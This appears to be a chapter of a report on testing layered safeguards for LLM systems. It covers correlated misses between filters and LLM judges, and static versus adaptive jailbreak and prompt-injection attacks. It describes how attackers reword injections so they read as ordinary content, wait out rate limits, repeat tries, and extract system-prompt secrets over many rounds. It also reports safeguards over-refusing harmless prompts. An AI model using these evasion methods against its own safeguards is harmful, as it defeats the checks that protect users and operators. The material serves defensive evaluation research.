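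| What the guard read | Guard's blocks | Main model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the first two cases can happen in real use. The third comes from a choice in the evaluation, because test data often contain the original request alongside the disguised version, and a tester can wrongly give the guard the original. Doing this cut the attack success rate from 25–48% to 1%. In real use, a guard would have to get past the disguise before it could read the original request.

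This choice affects some defenses much more than others. ECSO asks the main model to check its own answer and rewrite it if needed. Its largest measured benefit shrank from 63 percentage points to 3 when it read only what the attacker had sent. When Zhang and colleagues tested ECSO's steps separately, they found that most of the gain came from the rewriting step, which was answering the plain request instead of the disguised one. They had expected that the original request was helping ECSO detect harm. A third defense, which paraphrases the input several times, did about equally well either way.

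Zhang and colleagues found that several released test programs make this mistake easy, but they identified no published result that the mistake had inflated. Their evidence shows a risk in how researchers run these tests, but it doesn't show that most reported scores are wrong.

A system's total refusals can be high even when its guard blocks nothing. With 100 requests in images, one main model behind a text-only guard refused 91, and the guard produced none of those refusals. With a guard that can read images, the system refused all 100, and the guard produced 99 of those refusals. Text-only guards also blocked none of the harmless requests in images, because they never receive the image.

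A guard's share of refusals also differs from the share of harm it prevents. When WildGuard read the disguised requests as sent, it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100, but installing it reduced successful attacks by only 9 to 20 per 100. The main model would presumably have handled some of the blocked requests safely without the guard. To measure the harm prevented, a tester still needs a run without the guard.

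### Credit that disappears after paraphrasing

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) assigned credit to defenses for five of the ten risks to LLM applications listed by the security organisation OWASP. The study used four small simulated applications. One has no defenses, one has only a refusal filter made of eight text patterns, and one has only usage limits, including a cap of five requests per second. The fourth combines both defenses with access controls on tools and a filter that removes credentials and personal data. A scanner sent 17 prepared probes to each application and counted the signs of weakness.

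| Threat | No defenses | Refusal filter | Usage limits | All defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive access to tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the system's instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The usage limits cannot detect jailbreaks, but they seem to stop them because the scanner sent requests so quickly that the rate limit cut it off. Maiorano gives this explanation for both the jailbreak result and the zero for disclosure of sensitive information. An attacker who waited between requests could avoid the limit, so these zeros mostly reflect the scanner's speed.

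The refusal filter also did worse on a broader test. In the first test, it removed every sign of jailbreaks and leaked instructions, but many of the probes used the same well-known tricks as its patterns. On a broader set of 60 prompts, which Maiorano sent slowly enough to avoid the rate limit, it blocked only 4 of 20 jailbreaks and 2 of 8 attempts to extract the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote five paraphrases of each prompt. The filter blocked 5 of 100 paraphrased jailbreaks and none of the 40 paraphrased extraction attempts. The two tests count different things, but most of the drop in the filter's apparent effectiveness seems to have come before the paraphrasing.

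In the slower test, usage limits blocked 0% of the original prompts and 0% of the paraphrases, so paraphrasing could not have lowered the block rate. Maiorano nevertheless concludes that usage limits, unlike the filter, withstand paraphrasing. Usage limits do not depend on a prompt's wording, but this result gives no evidence that they stop these attacks.

Maiorano also put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defenses. The block rates matched those of the refusal filter alone, which Maiorano takes to mean that Gemini's safety training added nothing measurable. However, the test detected blocks only by an error code or one fixed refusal phrase, so it would have missed any refusal that Gemini worded differently.

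## Do component scores add up to a score for the whole system?

Developers can't calculate a system's miss rate from its components' miss rates unless they know how often the components fail on the same items, and testing each component separately doesn't show this. An ablation includes running the complete system, but developers often have only a separate score for each component, and they usually combine these scores by multiplying them.

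### The multiplication argument

Suppose an input filter and an LLM judge each miss 10% of attacks. If the judge catches 90% of what the filter misses, 1% of attacks get past both. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to techniques for making AI systems safe. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one of every 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, meaning that one technique's failure didn't change the others' chances of failing. If all ten always failed in the same cases, they would all fail 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

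*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, includes a short program for this calculation. For each kind of request, the program multiplies the miss rates of up to five components, which assumes that the components fail independently. It combines false alarms on the same assumption, so two filters that each block 2% of harmless requests would together block just under 4% (1 − 0.98²). According to the book, the assumption fails when components share a model family, because an input that gets past one model is likely to get past others in the family. It also fails when components are weak in the same language. If an input filter can't process Telugu written in Latin letters, the output filter probably can't either.

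### The joint miss rate of two components

The joint miss rate is the share of dangerous items that every component lets through. For two components that receive the same input, it is exactly

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the components' misses. It is positive if the components tend to miss the same items, negative if they tend to miss different ones, and zero if their misses are unrelated. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The covariance is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and each standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) because every item is either missed or caught. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the correct joint miss rate only when ρ is zero.

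Yang measured how often pairs of components missed the same item among the 560 dangerous items in the three AgentTrust test sets. The components were the AgentTrust rule layer and four LLM judges: three Claude models from Anthropic and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table shows two of the pairs, with correlations calculated from the formula.

| Pair | Miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate | Correlation |
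|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 items) | −0.02 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 items) | 0.43 |

Multiplying the components' miss rates gives a good estimate of the combined miss rate for the rule layer and a judge, but a poor one for two judges. Opus missed about a tenth of all the dangerous items but half of those that Haiku missed. Adding Opus to Haiku still halves the miss rate, whereas multiplication would predict a more than ninefold reduction.

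### Counting equivalent layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent layers. This is the number of independent components, all with the same typical miss rate, that would produce the measured joint rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

The typical miss rate g is the geometric mean of the components' miss rates, or √(p₁p₂) for two components. For Haiku and Opus, g is 10.5%, so one layer with that miss rate would let through 10.5% of the items and two independent layers would let through 1.1%. Together, Haiku and Opus let through 5.2%, which is equivalent to 1.32 layers. The rule layer and Opus were equivalent to 2.06 layers, slightly more than two because their misses overlapped slightly less than expected by chance. Across all the pairs, two judges were equivalent to between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, and the rule layer with one judge to between 1.80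 and 2.13.

The number of equivalent layers measures overlap between two components, so it doesn't show how safe the pair is. It can also be high when one component adds no protection. The list of 50 dangerous commands from the original AgentTrust paper misses 86% of the 560 items. If it were paired with a judge, the pair would count as at least 1.83 equivalent layers even if the list caught nothing that the judge missed. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value for each pair, which is 1.00 for Haiku with Opus and 1.06 for the rule layer with Opus.

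A DeepSeek judge paired with each of the other four came to only 1.31 to 1.43 layers, even though judges from different companies might be expected to make different mistakes. Pairs of Claude judges came to 1.21 to 1.32 layers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar problem in a task unrelated to safety. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Unlike Yang's calculation, this one concerns majority votes rather than cases where every component fails, but both results suggest that adding language models gives much less protection against error than their number implies.

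### A better component score that changed nothing

Yang's extra rules for cloud services and build systems raised the rule layer's accuracy on the 189-item set and lowered its miss rate across all 560 dangerous items from 13.9% to 11.1%. (The 13.9% is higher than the 13.4% above because it counts "review" verdicts as misses.) A developer who looked only at the rule layer's score would conclude that the extra rules made the system safer.

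Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted the dangerous items that all three missed but the rule layer caught. The total across the groups was 86 both with and without the extra rules, and the items were the same. On the 189-item set, all four judges had already caught every dangerous item that the extra rules newly caught.

A fourth judge added only 22 catches on the same count, in which one item can appear in several groups. The list of 50 commands added 9 more, despite its miss rate of 86%. A component's own score therefore poorly predicted how many catches it would add.

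This was only one set of extra rules, and nearly all of the new items it caught came from one test set, so other additions might do better. The extra rules might also help against an attacker who had found a way to fool the judges, which Yang didn't test. The number of equivalent layers would have been misleading here too. On the 189-item set, it fell from 1.76 to 1.56 for the rule layer and Haiku, even though the number of items both missed stayed at seven.

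### Counting requests for human review

The GPT-5.5 judge returned "review", which sends an action to a human, for 47 of the 560 dangerous items. The other components each returned it for between 2 and 17. Yang calculated every result twice, once counting "review" as a catch and once as a miss, and lists five conclusions that depended on this choice.

| Measurement | "Review" is a catch | "Review" is a miss |
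|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation between GPT-5.5's misses and another judge's | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 and another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Items GPT-5.5 caught that all three Claude judges missed | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which the rule layer and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

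If "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 looks like by far the most accurate judge and the one whose errors overlap least with the others', but it looks ordinary on both measures if "review" counts as a miss. Yang says all five conclusions reverse under the stricter count, though some only become weaker or stronger. For example, GPT-5.5 still adds 13 items to those the Claude judges catch.

The right way to count a "review" verdict depends on what happens next. The verdict can prevent harm if a competent person examines the action before it runs, but not if nobody is available and the action eventually runs. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so we can't tell from the study which count is better. A test of the judge alone could hide this issue entirely, because a judge that sends every difficult case to a human would get an excellent score.

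### Why these results don't establish independence

The close match between the rule layer and Opus depends on only seven joint misses. The 95% interval for their joint miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the predicted 1.4%.

Yang also ran a formal test of independence, with limits set in advance, on four pairs of rule layer and judge. A pair passed only if the data showed that a miss by the rule layer changed the odds of a miss by the judge by less than a factor of two in either direction. None of the four passed. They did pass a looser test, but so did two judges whose errors were clearly correlated, so Yang rejected that test as evidence.

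The results also vary between test sets. On RedCode-Exec, where every component missed most of the items, pairing the rule layer with a judge gave results only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

Some results did hold up when Yang repeated them. An older version of Opus than Yang had requested answered 50 of the 112 batches of items, but the misses of both the older and newer versions had almost no correlation with the rule layer's. The contrast between the two kinds of pair appeared again when Yang ran the Claude judges with fixed versions.

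None of these tests included an attacker, who would look for more inputs like the seven that got past both components.

### Separate attacks, shared prompts and attacks on the whole system

The formula for the joint miss rate requires both components to receive the same input. Tests against attackers often don't meet this condition, because the attacker can write new prompts for each safeguard. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse.

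| Quantity | What the tester does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Co-vulnerability | Attacks each safeguard separately, with the same harmful requests but different wording | Whether the same requests can get past each safeguard |
| Co-failure | Sends identical prompts to every safeguard | Whether the safeguards miss the same prompts |
| Residual | Attacks the complete system | How often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards together |

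Suppose an attacker wants help breaking into someone's email account. One safeguard blocks strange strings of characters, so the attacker gets past it with a fluent but openly criminal request. Another is a guard model that looks for criminal intent, so the attacker gets past it with a scrambled version of the request. Co-vulnerability is high because both safeguards can be beaten on this request, but co-failure may be low because each would have blocked the prompt that beat the other.

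Component scores don't give the risk that remains when all the safeguards run together. An attacker needs one prompt that gets past every safeguard, and may find it only by attacking them all at once. Some safeguards also alter the prompt or the model's instructions, so later safeguards receive different input from what they received when tested alone.

### Results for seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023:

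- a filter that blocks improbable text
- a filter that blocks unusual fragments of text
- a guard model
- two probes, which are simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activations at different depths
- a system prompt that encourages refusals
- an aggregator, which runs several slightly scrambled copies of each prompt and returns a response of whichever kind is in the majority, refusals or answers

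The main attack was a program that combined each of 100 harmful requests with various framing sentences, kept the combinations that worked best against the target safeguard, and then varied those. The researchers ran it three times with different random choices.

In the first test, which used no safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of the requests. Success in one run had an average correlation of 0.620 with success in another. Since there were no safeguards, this correlation came mainly from some requests being easier than others to get past the main model.

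A correlation between two safeguards is little evidence of a shared weakness unless it exceeds this baseline. For the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ran from 0.488 to 0.646. The highest is only 0.026 above the baseline, and the three estimates behind the baseline differ by up to 0.094. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any of these pairs shares a weakness beyond what the attack finds without safeguards. It doesn't show that the safeguards are independent either, since that would require correlations near zero.

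To measure co-failure, the researchers sent 800 attack prompts to every safeguard. The filter for improbable text and one of the probes had a correlation of 1, the highest possible, because neither blocked any prompts. Testers can detect this by also running the prompts without safeguards, which here gave the same results as running them with either of these two.

To see whether separate tests could predict the residual, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated a combined estimate, which counts a request as successful only if it got past every safeguard when each was attacked separately. They also estimated false refusals by counting each harmless prompt that led to a refusal with at least one safeguard.

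| Measurement | Estimate from separate tests | Complete system |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, six safeguards without the guard model | 47% | 57% |
| Attack success, all seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Harmless prompts refused, all seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |

The guard model stopped nearly all attacks, so the system with all seven safeguards let through too few for a useful comparison. With the other six safeguards, the estimate was 10 points too low. Multiplying the six attack success rates would have given about 14%, a far worse estimate, partly because each rate already reflects the main model's own refusals and multiplying counts those refusals six times.

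Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but luck in the attacks could also explain much of it. The estimate counts a request only if six separate searches all succeeded, while the attack on the complete system requires only one successful search. With no safeguards, one search succeeds on 74% of requests, but the correlation of 0.620 between the outcomes of two searches on the same request implies that both would succeed on only about 67%. Combining two tests would therefore underestimate the attack success rate by about 7 percentage points even if the safeguards did nothing. When the researchers attacked four pairs of safeguards, the estimates were 7 to 9 points too low. Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on the estimate would think the system safer than it was.

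The complete system refused 23 of the 100 harmless prompts, even though none of them had led to a refusal when the safeguards were tested one at a time. Luck can't explain this gap, because nobody searched for harmless prompts and the gap was the same in all three runs. The system prompt and the aggregator both change how the main model responds, and together they seem to cause refusals that neither causes alone.

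Assuming that the safeguards refused prompts independently would have given a predicted refusal rate of 81%, close to the measured 83%, but only because two errors nearly cancelled out. The safeguards tended to refuse the same prompts, which lowered the overall rate, while interactions between them raised it. The complete system also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

The results also depend on the attacker. The guard model let through 3% of the main attacks but 19% of those from a language model that rewrote its own prompts, although that attacker made only about a thirtieth as many attempts.

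The percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems, because both models in the study, Vicuna-7B and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, are old and small. On Llama 2, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna, the estimated attack success rate with the six safeguards was 1.3% and the measured rate was 6.3%. The error was in the same direction as on Vicuna, but the attack succeeded too rarely to give a stable baseline correlation.

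### How shared difficulty makes components fail together

Two components can fail on the same items even if they share no code, training data or designers. If some items are hard for both, a miss by one component is a sign that the item is hard, so the other is more likely to miss it too.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the mathematics for safety-critical software, where engineers sometimes ask separate teams to write programs for the same job in the hope that they won't all fail at once. The difficulty of an input, θ(x), is the probability that a program written for the job will fail on it. Even if the teams work entirely independently, the probability that two programs both fail on a random input is

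E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the prediction from multiplying. The variance of the difficulty is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. In a five-input example from *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a program fails 0.58% of the time on average. Multiplication predicts that two programs will fail together 0.003% of the time, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high.

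Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Still, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

If two components work in different ways, different inputs may be hard for each. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between the two components' difficulties, which can be small or negative. This may be why the rule layer and a judge overlap less than two judges do. For example, a judge may misclassify an oddly worded command that matches a rule exactly, but flag an email that leaks a client list and matches no rule.

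Researchers disagree about how much of the measured correlation comes from difficulty. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request got past the unprotected model, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on how one measures it and counts "review" verdicts. In Kohli's main test, difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answer, which may not match how hard the question is for language models.

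### Why items written for one component hide shared difficulty

In the office assistant example, the rule layer does much worse on dangerous actions that depend on intent. Suppose the LLM judge also does worse on these actions, and that the two components' errors are independent within each type of action.

| Type of action | Share of dangerous actions | Rule layer misses | Judge misses | Both miss |
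|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signature | 40% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Depends on intent | 60% | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| All | 100% | 50% | 12.8% | 9.6% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates gives 6.4%, but the true joint miss rate is 9.6% because intent is harder for both components.

If the developers test both components on items written from the rule layer's pattern list, all with fixed signatures, they find a joint miss rate of 0.1%. This equals the product of the components' separate miss rates, so their errors seem to be independent. The developers can't tell from this test that both components do worse on another type of item, because it includes only one type.

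Testing each component on its own benchmark also gives a poor estimate. Suppose the developers test the rule layer on signature items and the judge on intent items, then multiply the two scores, 5% and 20%, to get 1%. The true joint rate is nearly ten times as high. Both scores are correct for their own items, but the rule layer's score is far too low for dangerous actions in general. The developers also can't calculate the correlation between the components' results, because they didn't test any item on both.

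The mix of items can hide a correlation between components' failures even when every component receives every item. Littlewood and colleagues divide the covariance between two components' failures into a part that comes from differences between groups of inputs and a part that arises within the groups. These parts can cancel out, as they seem to have done for the rule layer and Opus. The rule layer did far worse on the 189-item set than on the 630-item set, while Opus showed the opposite pattern. Yang's figures imply that Opus missed only one dangerous item in the 189-item set and about 47 in the 630-item set.

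Multiplying the overall miss rates predicts about eight items that both components missed, close to the seven that Yang found. But if the errors were independent within each of the three sets, both components would have missed only about four of the same items. In the 630-item set, they jointly missed six, about twice as many as independence would predict. With counts this small, the excess could be due to chance, and Yang found no statistically significant correlation after adjusting for the test set. Still, the multiplied prediction comes close partly because of how many items came from each set, and a different mix could have made the same two components look clearly correlated.

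## What changes when attackers choose their own inputs?

People who attack an AI system aren't limited to the inputs in a benchmark. If one attempt fails, they can change it and try again, or attack another part of the system. Unconstrained adversarial testing imitates this by letting testers choose any input and attack any part of the system, within a stated budget and scope. It often finds failures that a fixed set of items misses. But its results depend on the testers' skills, goals and budget, so it can also make a system look safer or less safe than it is.

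### Five differences from a component-targeted benchmark

Suppose the office assistant's developers hide instructions in 200 invoices and use them to test its input filter. They also hire a team of attackers for two weeks and ask them to make the assistant send a company file to an outside address.

| | Component-targeted benchmark | Unconstrained adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the inputs | The developers, before the test | The attackers, during the test |
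| What they may attack | The input filter | Any part of the assistant within the agreed scope |
| Whether testers learn from failures | No, the invoices stay the same | Yes, each failed attempt can shape the next |
| When testing stops | After the last invoice | When an attack succeeds or the two weeks end |
| What the number means | An average over 200 invoices | The best result the attackers found within the budget |

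If the filter misses 10 of the 200 invoices, its miss rate on the benchmark is 5%. The attackers might fail 300 times and then find a wording that works every time. Their success rate per attempt would then be 1 in 301, or 0.3%, but that doesn't mean the assistant is safer than the filter alone, because the worst case matters more here than the average. The more informative result is that this team found a successful attack within two weeks.

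Many studies mix features from both columns. Most of those below use an adaptive attacker, a person or program that revises its inputs in response to the defense, but they test one defense at a time and set the attacker's goals in advance. They are good evidence of what happens when an attacker can learn from failures, but weaker evidence of what happens when the attacker can also choose which part of a system to attack.

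### Static and adaptive results for the same defenses

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using either static tests, whose inputs are fixed before the tester sees the defense, or general attack programs not adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses.

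Two of the defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, add markers or reminders to the prompt so that the model keeps to the user's task. Static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while a search program that asks an LLM to revise its earlier attempts succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters.

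More than 500 people also attacked the defenses in an online competition. On a subset of the scenarios, the static attack succeeded in none, the search program in 69%, and the human testers together in all of them. The human figure combines the attempts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show how often any one of them would have succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break these defenses, not how hard it would be. They set no tight limit on computing power and gave the search program the filters' confidence scores. They warn against ranking the defenses by these figures, because they did not test them all on the same benchmarks.

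*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a much weaker attacker. It builds on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated banking, messaging and travel tasks while reading text that an attacker has altered. AgentDojo's injections are fixed, but AutoDojo has an LLM write new ones over six rounds. After each round, the LLM receives only a count of how many times its latest injection worked. It isn't told which defense it is facing.

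The table gives their results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Each attack success figure covers the same 389 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

| Defense | What it does | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | Deletes sentences that a classifier flags | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
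| DataFilter | Uses an LLM to delete injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | Checks actions against a plan made in advance | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Allows only tool calls that fit a policy for the task | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| CaMeL | Stops untrusted text from controlling tool calls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard matches CaMeL on the static test but falls far behind Progent on the adaptive test, even though Progent did worse than PIGuard on the static one. PIGuard looks for text that reads like an instruction, and AutoDojo learned to write injections that read like ordinary content. Progent and CaMeL restrict what the agent may do, so rewording an injection helps the attacker much less. CaMeL had a perfect score, but the agent completed only about a quarter of its harmless tasks under it, compared with two thirds with no defense.

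With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, the adaptive attack AutoDojo succeeded only 1.8% of the time with no defense and 0.8% with PIGuard. Adaptive attacks therefore succeeded against PIGuard 0.8%, 28% or 71% of the time, depending on the agent, the attacker's information and the amount of computing, so none of these figures holds for PIGuard in general.

A third comparison also found a large gap, though part of it may come from the choice of cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defenses. With a small Qwen model as the agent, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. With a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 points.

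He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases. The adaptive attacks were expensive, so they ran those on only 40 cases, which they call a "vulnerable subset". If those cases were easier to attack than the rest, as the name suggests, comparing the two sets of results overstates the benefit of adapting. AutoDojo doesn't have this problem, because both of its attacks were run on the same cases.

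Government testers have reached similar conclusions. NIST's *Technical Blog* describes tests of agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, by the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute ran its January 2025 test with a modified version of AgentDojo and released the code as *AgentDojo-Inspect*. The average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the institute repeated its attacks, according to a summary by the software company Weights & Biases.

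That rise is smaller than it might seem. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each try, at least one of two tries would succeed 82% of the time, and at least one of three would succeed 92% of the time. So unless the institute made only two attempts per attack, some attacks probably had a much lower chance of success than others, and repeating them helped little.

In a later post, NIST argues that security evaluations must keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to each target. It recommends competitions between human testers as one way to do this. It also reports that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier than leading US models to hijack into actions such as sending phishing emails or running malware.

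### An output filter that leaked nothing

Some safeguards do withstand long adaptive attacks, but others fail only after many rounds. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a database access ID, in a chatbot's system prompt. An LLM-based attacker tried to extract them, sending ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds. Four defenses gave the chatbot extra instructions, and a fifth screened the user's messages. All five eventually allowed complete or nearly complete disclosure, after 39 to 277 rounds.

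An output filter in ordinary application code did much better, leaking nothing in 15,000 attacks. (The paper also describes the test as six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.) The filter blocks any reply that contains text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues explain that an attacker can phrase a request in endless ways, but the filter only has to find a few known strings in the reply. It applies the same rule even when the attacker has misled the chatbot.

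But the test counts leaks in nearly the same way as the filter detects them. The scoring program searches each reply for exact copies of the secrets, the chatbot's name or long phrases from the system prompt. If the chatbot encoded a secret or described it in other words, the reply could pass the filter and not be counted as a leak, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Their result therefore supports the claim that the filter blocks exact copies, but it doesn't show that the secrets are safe.

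The filter also left the attacker with little to learn from. One of the attacker's main methods was to refine messages that had partly worked, but every message scored zero.

An ablation in the same study supports a smaller role for the filter than the headline result does. When the researchers combined all the defenses except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The most severe leak scored 0.10, below the 0.30 assigned to a single secret, so no exact copy of a secret got out in that run either. The test of the filter alone is better evidence that it works, since the same chatbot with no defense had disclosed its whole system prompt by round 9.

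### Testers' skills and incentives

An attack can fail because the defense is strong or because the attacker is weak. When Ma and colleagues gave four other attack programs the same budget as AutoDojo, the best of them succeeded against PIGuard 18.1% of the time, compared with 28.0% for AutoDojo. A developer who had tested PIGuard with only those four programs would have thought it considerably safer.

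The two explanations are especially hard to separate when the attacker changes along with the defender. Deep and colleagues tested three models with no added defense, using each model as both attacker and defender. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst result. The researchers attribute the difference to Claude's greater resistance. Claude may also have been a less effective attacker, which the experiment can't rule out because no model attacked a different one.

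Human testers can overlook attacks too. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) cite research that found that most company employees who do this work have limited knowledge of fields such as linguistics and law, and that most testing is in English. They also argue that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. Such a team could fail to try attacks in another language or through a neglected tool, even if the rules allowed both.

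If a competition pays for each success, a tester who has found one weakness can earn more by using it again than by looking for another. He et al. describe the same problem in automated attackers, which tend to repeat one successful approach when rewarded only for success. To counter this, they gave their own attacker an extra reward for approaches its earlier attacks hadn't used.

For this reason, the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how many weaknesses a defense has. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. These totals also depend on how many people attacked each defense, how long they kept trying and how often they reused an idea, so the higher total doesn't mean Spotlighting is weaker.

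Unlike attackers, developers who test their own defenses have an incentive to stop before they find a flaw. Nasr and colleagues still advise researchers to attack their own work, because a defense's designers are often best placed to find its flaws. They also recommend making it easy for outsiders to attack the defense.

### The goals and the budget

The choice of tasks still biases a benchmark when attackers choose their own wording. In AutoDojo, the attacker writes the injection, but the benchmark's designers chose what the user asks for and what the attacker wants. Ma and colleagues found that attacks work better when the user leaves more to the agent. With PIGuard protecting the GPT-4o-mini agent, the attacks' success rate depended heavily on the user's request.

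| What the user specifies | Attack cases | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The action and all its details | 127 | 17.3% |
| The action, but not all its details | 238 | 31.1% |
| Neither, for example "do everything on my to-do list" | 24 | 54.2% |

The last group has a weight of only 6% in the overall rate of 28.0%. If the three groups had equal weight, the rate would be about 34%. It could be higher still for users who mostly hand over open-ended tasks, though the 54.2% comes from only four different user requests. The selection bias formula therefore still applies to the tasks in an adaptive test, even though the attacker writes the inputs.

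Some requests used to test jailbreaks are poor examples of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of supposedly forbidden requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. The comparison had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two GPT models, but many of those successes may have been acceptable answers.

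A test's budget determines how much of the attacker's search it covers. One of Deep and colleagues' defenses repeats the security rules before and after the rest of the prompt. After 25 rounds, it had leaked only minor fragments, in 0.4% of attacks, but it collapsed at round 277. Its severity scores stayed low for most of that time and then jumped in a single round, so a developer watching them would have had little warning.

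In other cases a larger budget adds less. AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Nearly all the gain after the sixth round came from the travel tasks. The rates for banking and messaging had levelled off, but a different attacker might still raise them.

### One success in k tries

An attack success rate that counts goals rather than attempts rises with the number of tries. If a tester makes k independent tries and each has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is

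1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to criticise a comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2. The first method appeared to succeed on 89% of requests and the second on only 31%. But the first collected 392 responses to each request and counted as successful if any one was harmful, while the second collected only one response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98% (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Because the two rates measure different things, the comparison doesn't show that the first method is better.

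Repeating a request many times can work about as well as a clever attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests 50 times to another version of Llama 2, with no jailbreak and a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, the best scored 88% on the same model and most of the others scored below 60%. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the two studies used different judges, but anyone who reports the best of many attempts should first check what plain repetition achieves.

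The number of tries can also change which system looks safer. Suppose a tester has 100 goals and two versions of the office assistant. The first version has a 2% chance of failing on each try, whatever the goal. The second always fails on two of the goals and never on the other 98. With one try per goal, both have an expected attack success rate of 2%. With 50 tries per goal, the first version's expected rate rises to 64%, while the second's stays at 2%.

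Which version is safer depends on the attacker. Someone who can try only once has the same average chance against both, so a single success rate doesn't distinguish them. With repeated attempts, an attacker will do better against the first version on most goals, but will succeed on the first try against the second if they want one of the two goals on which it always fails.

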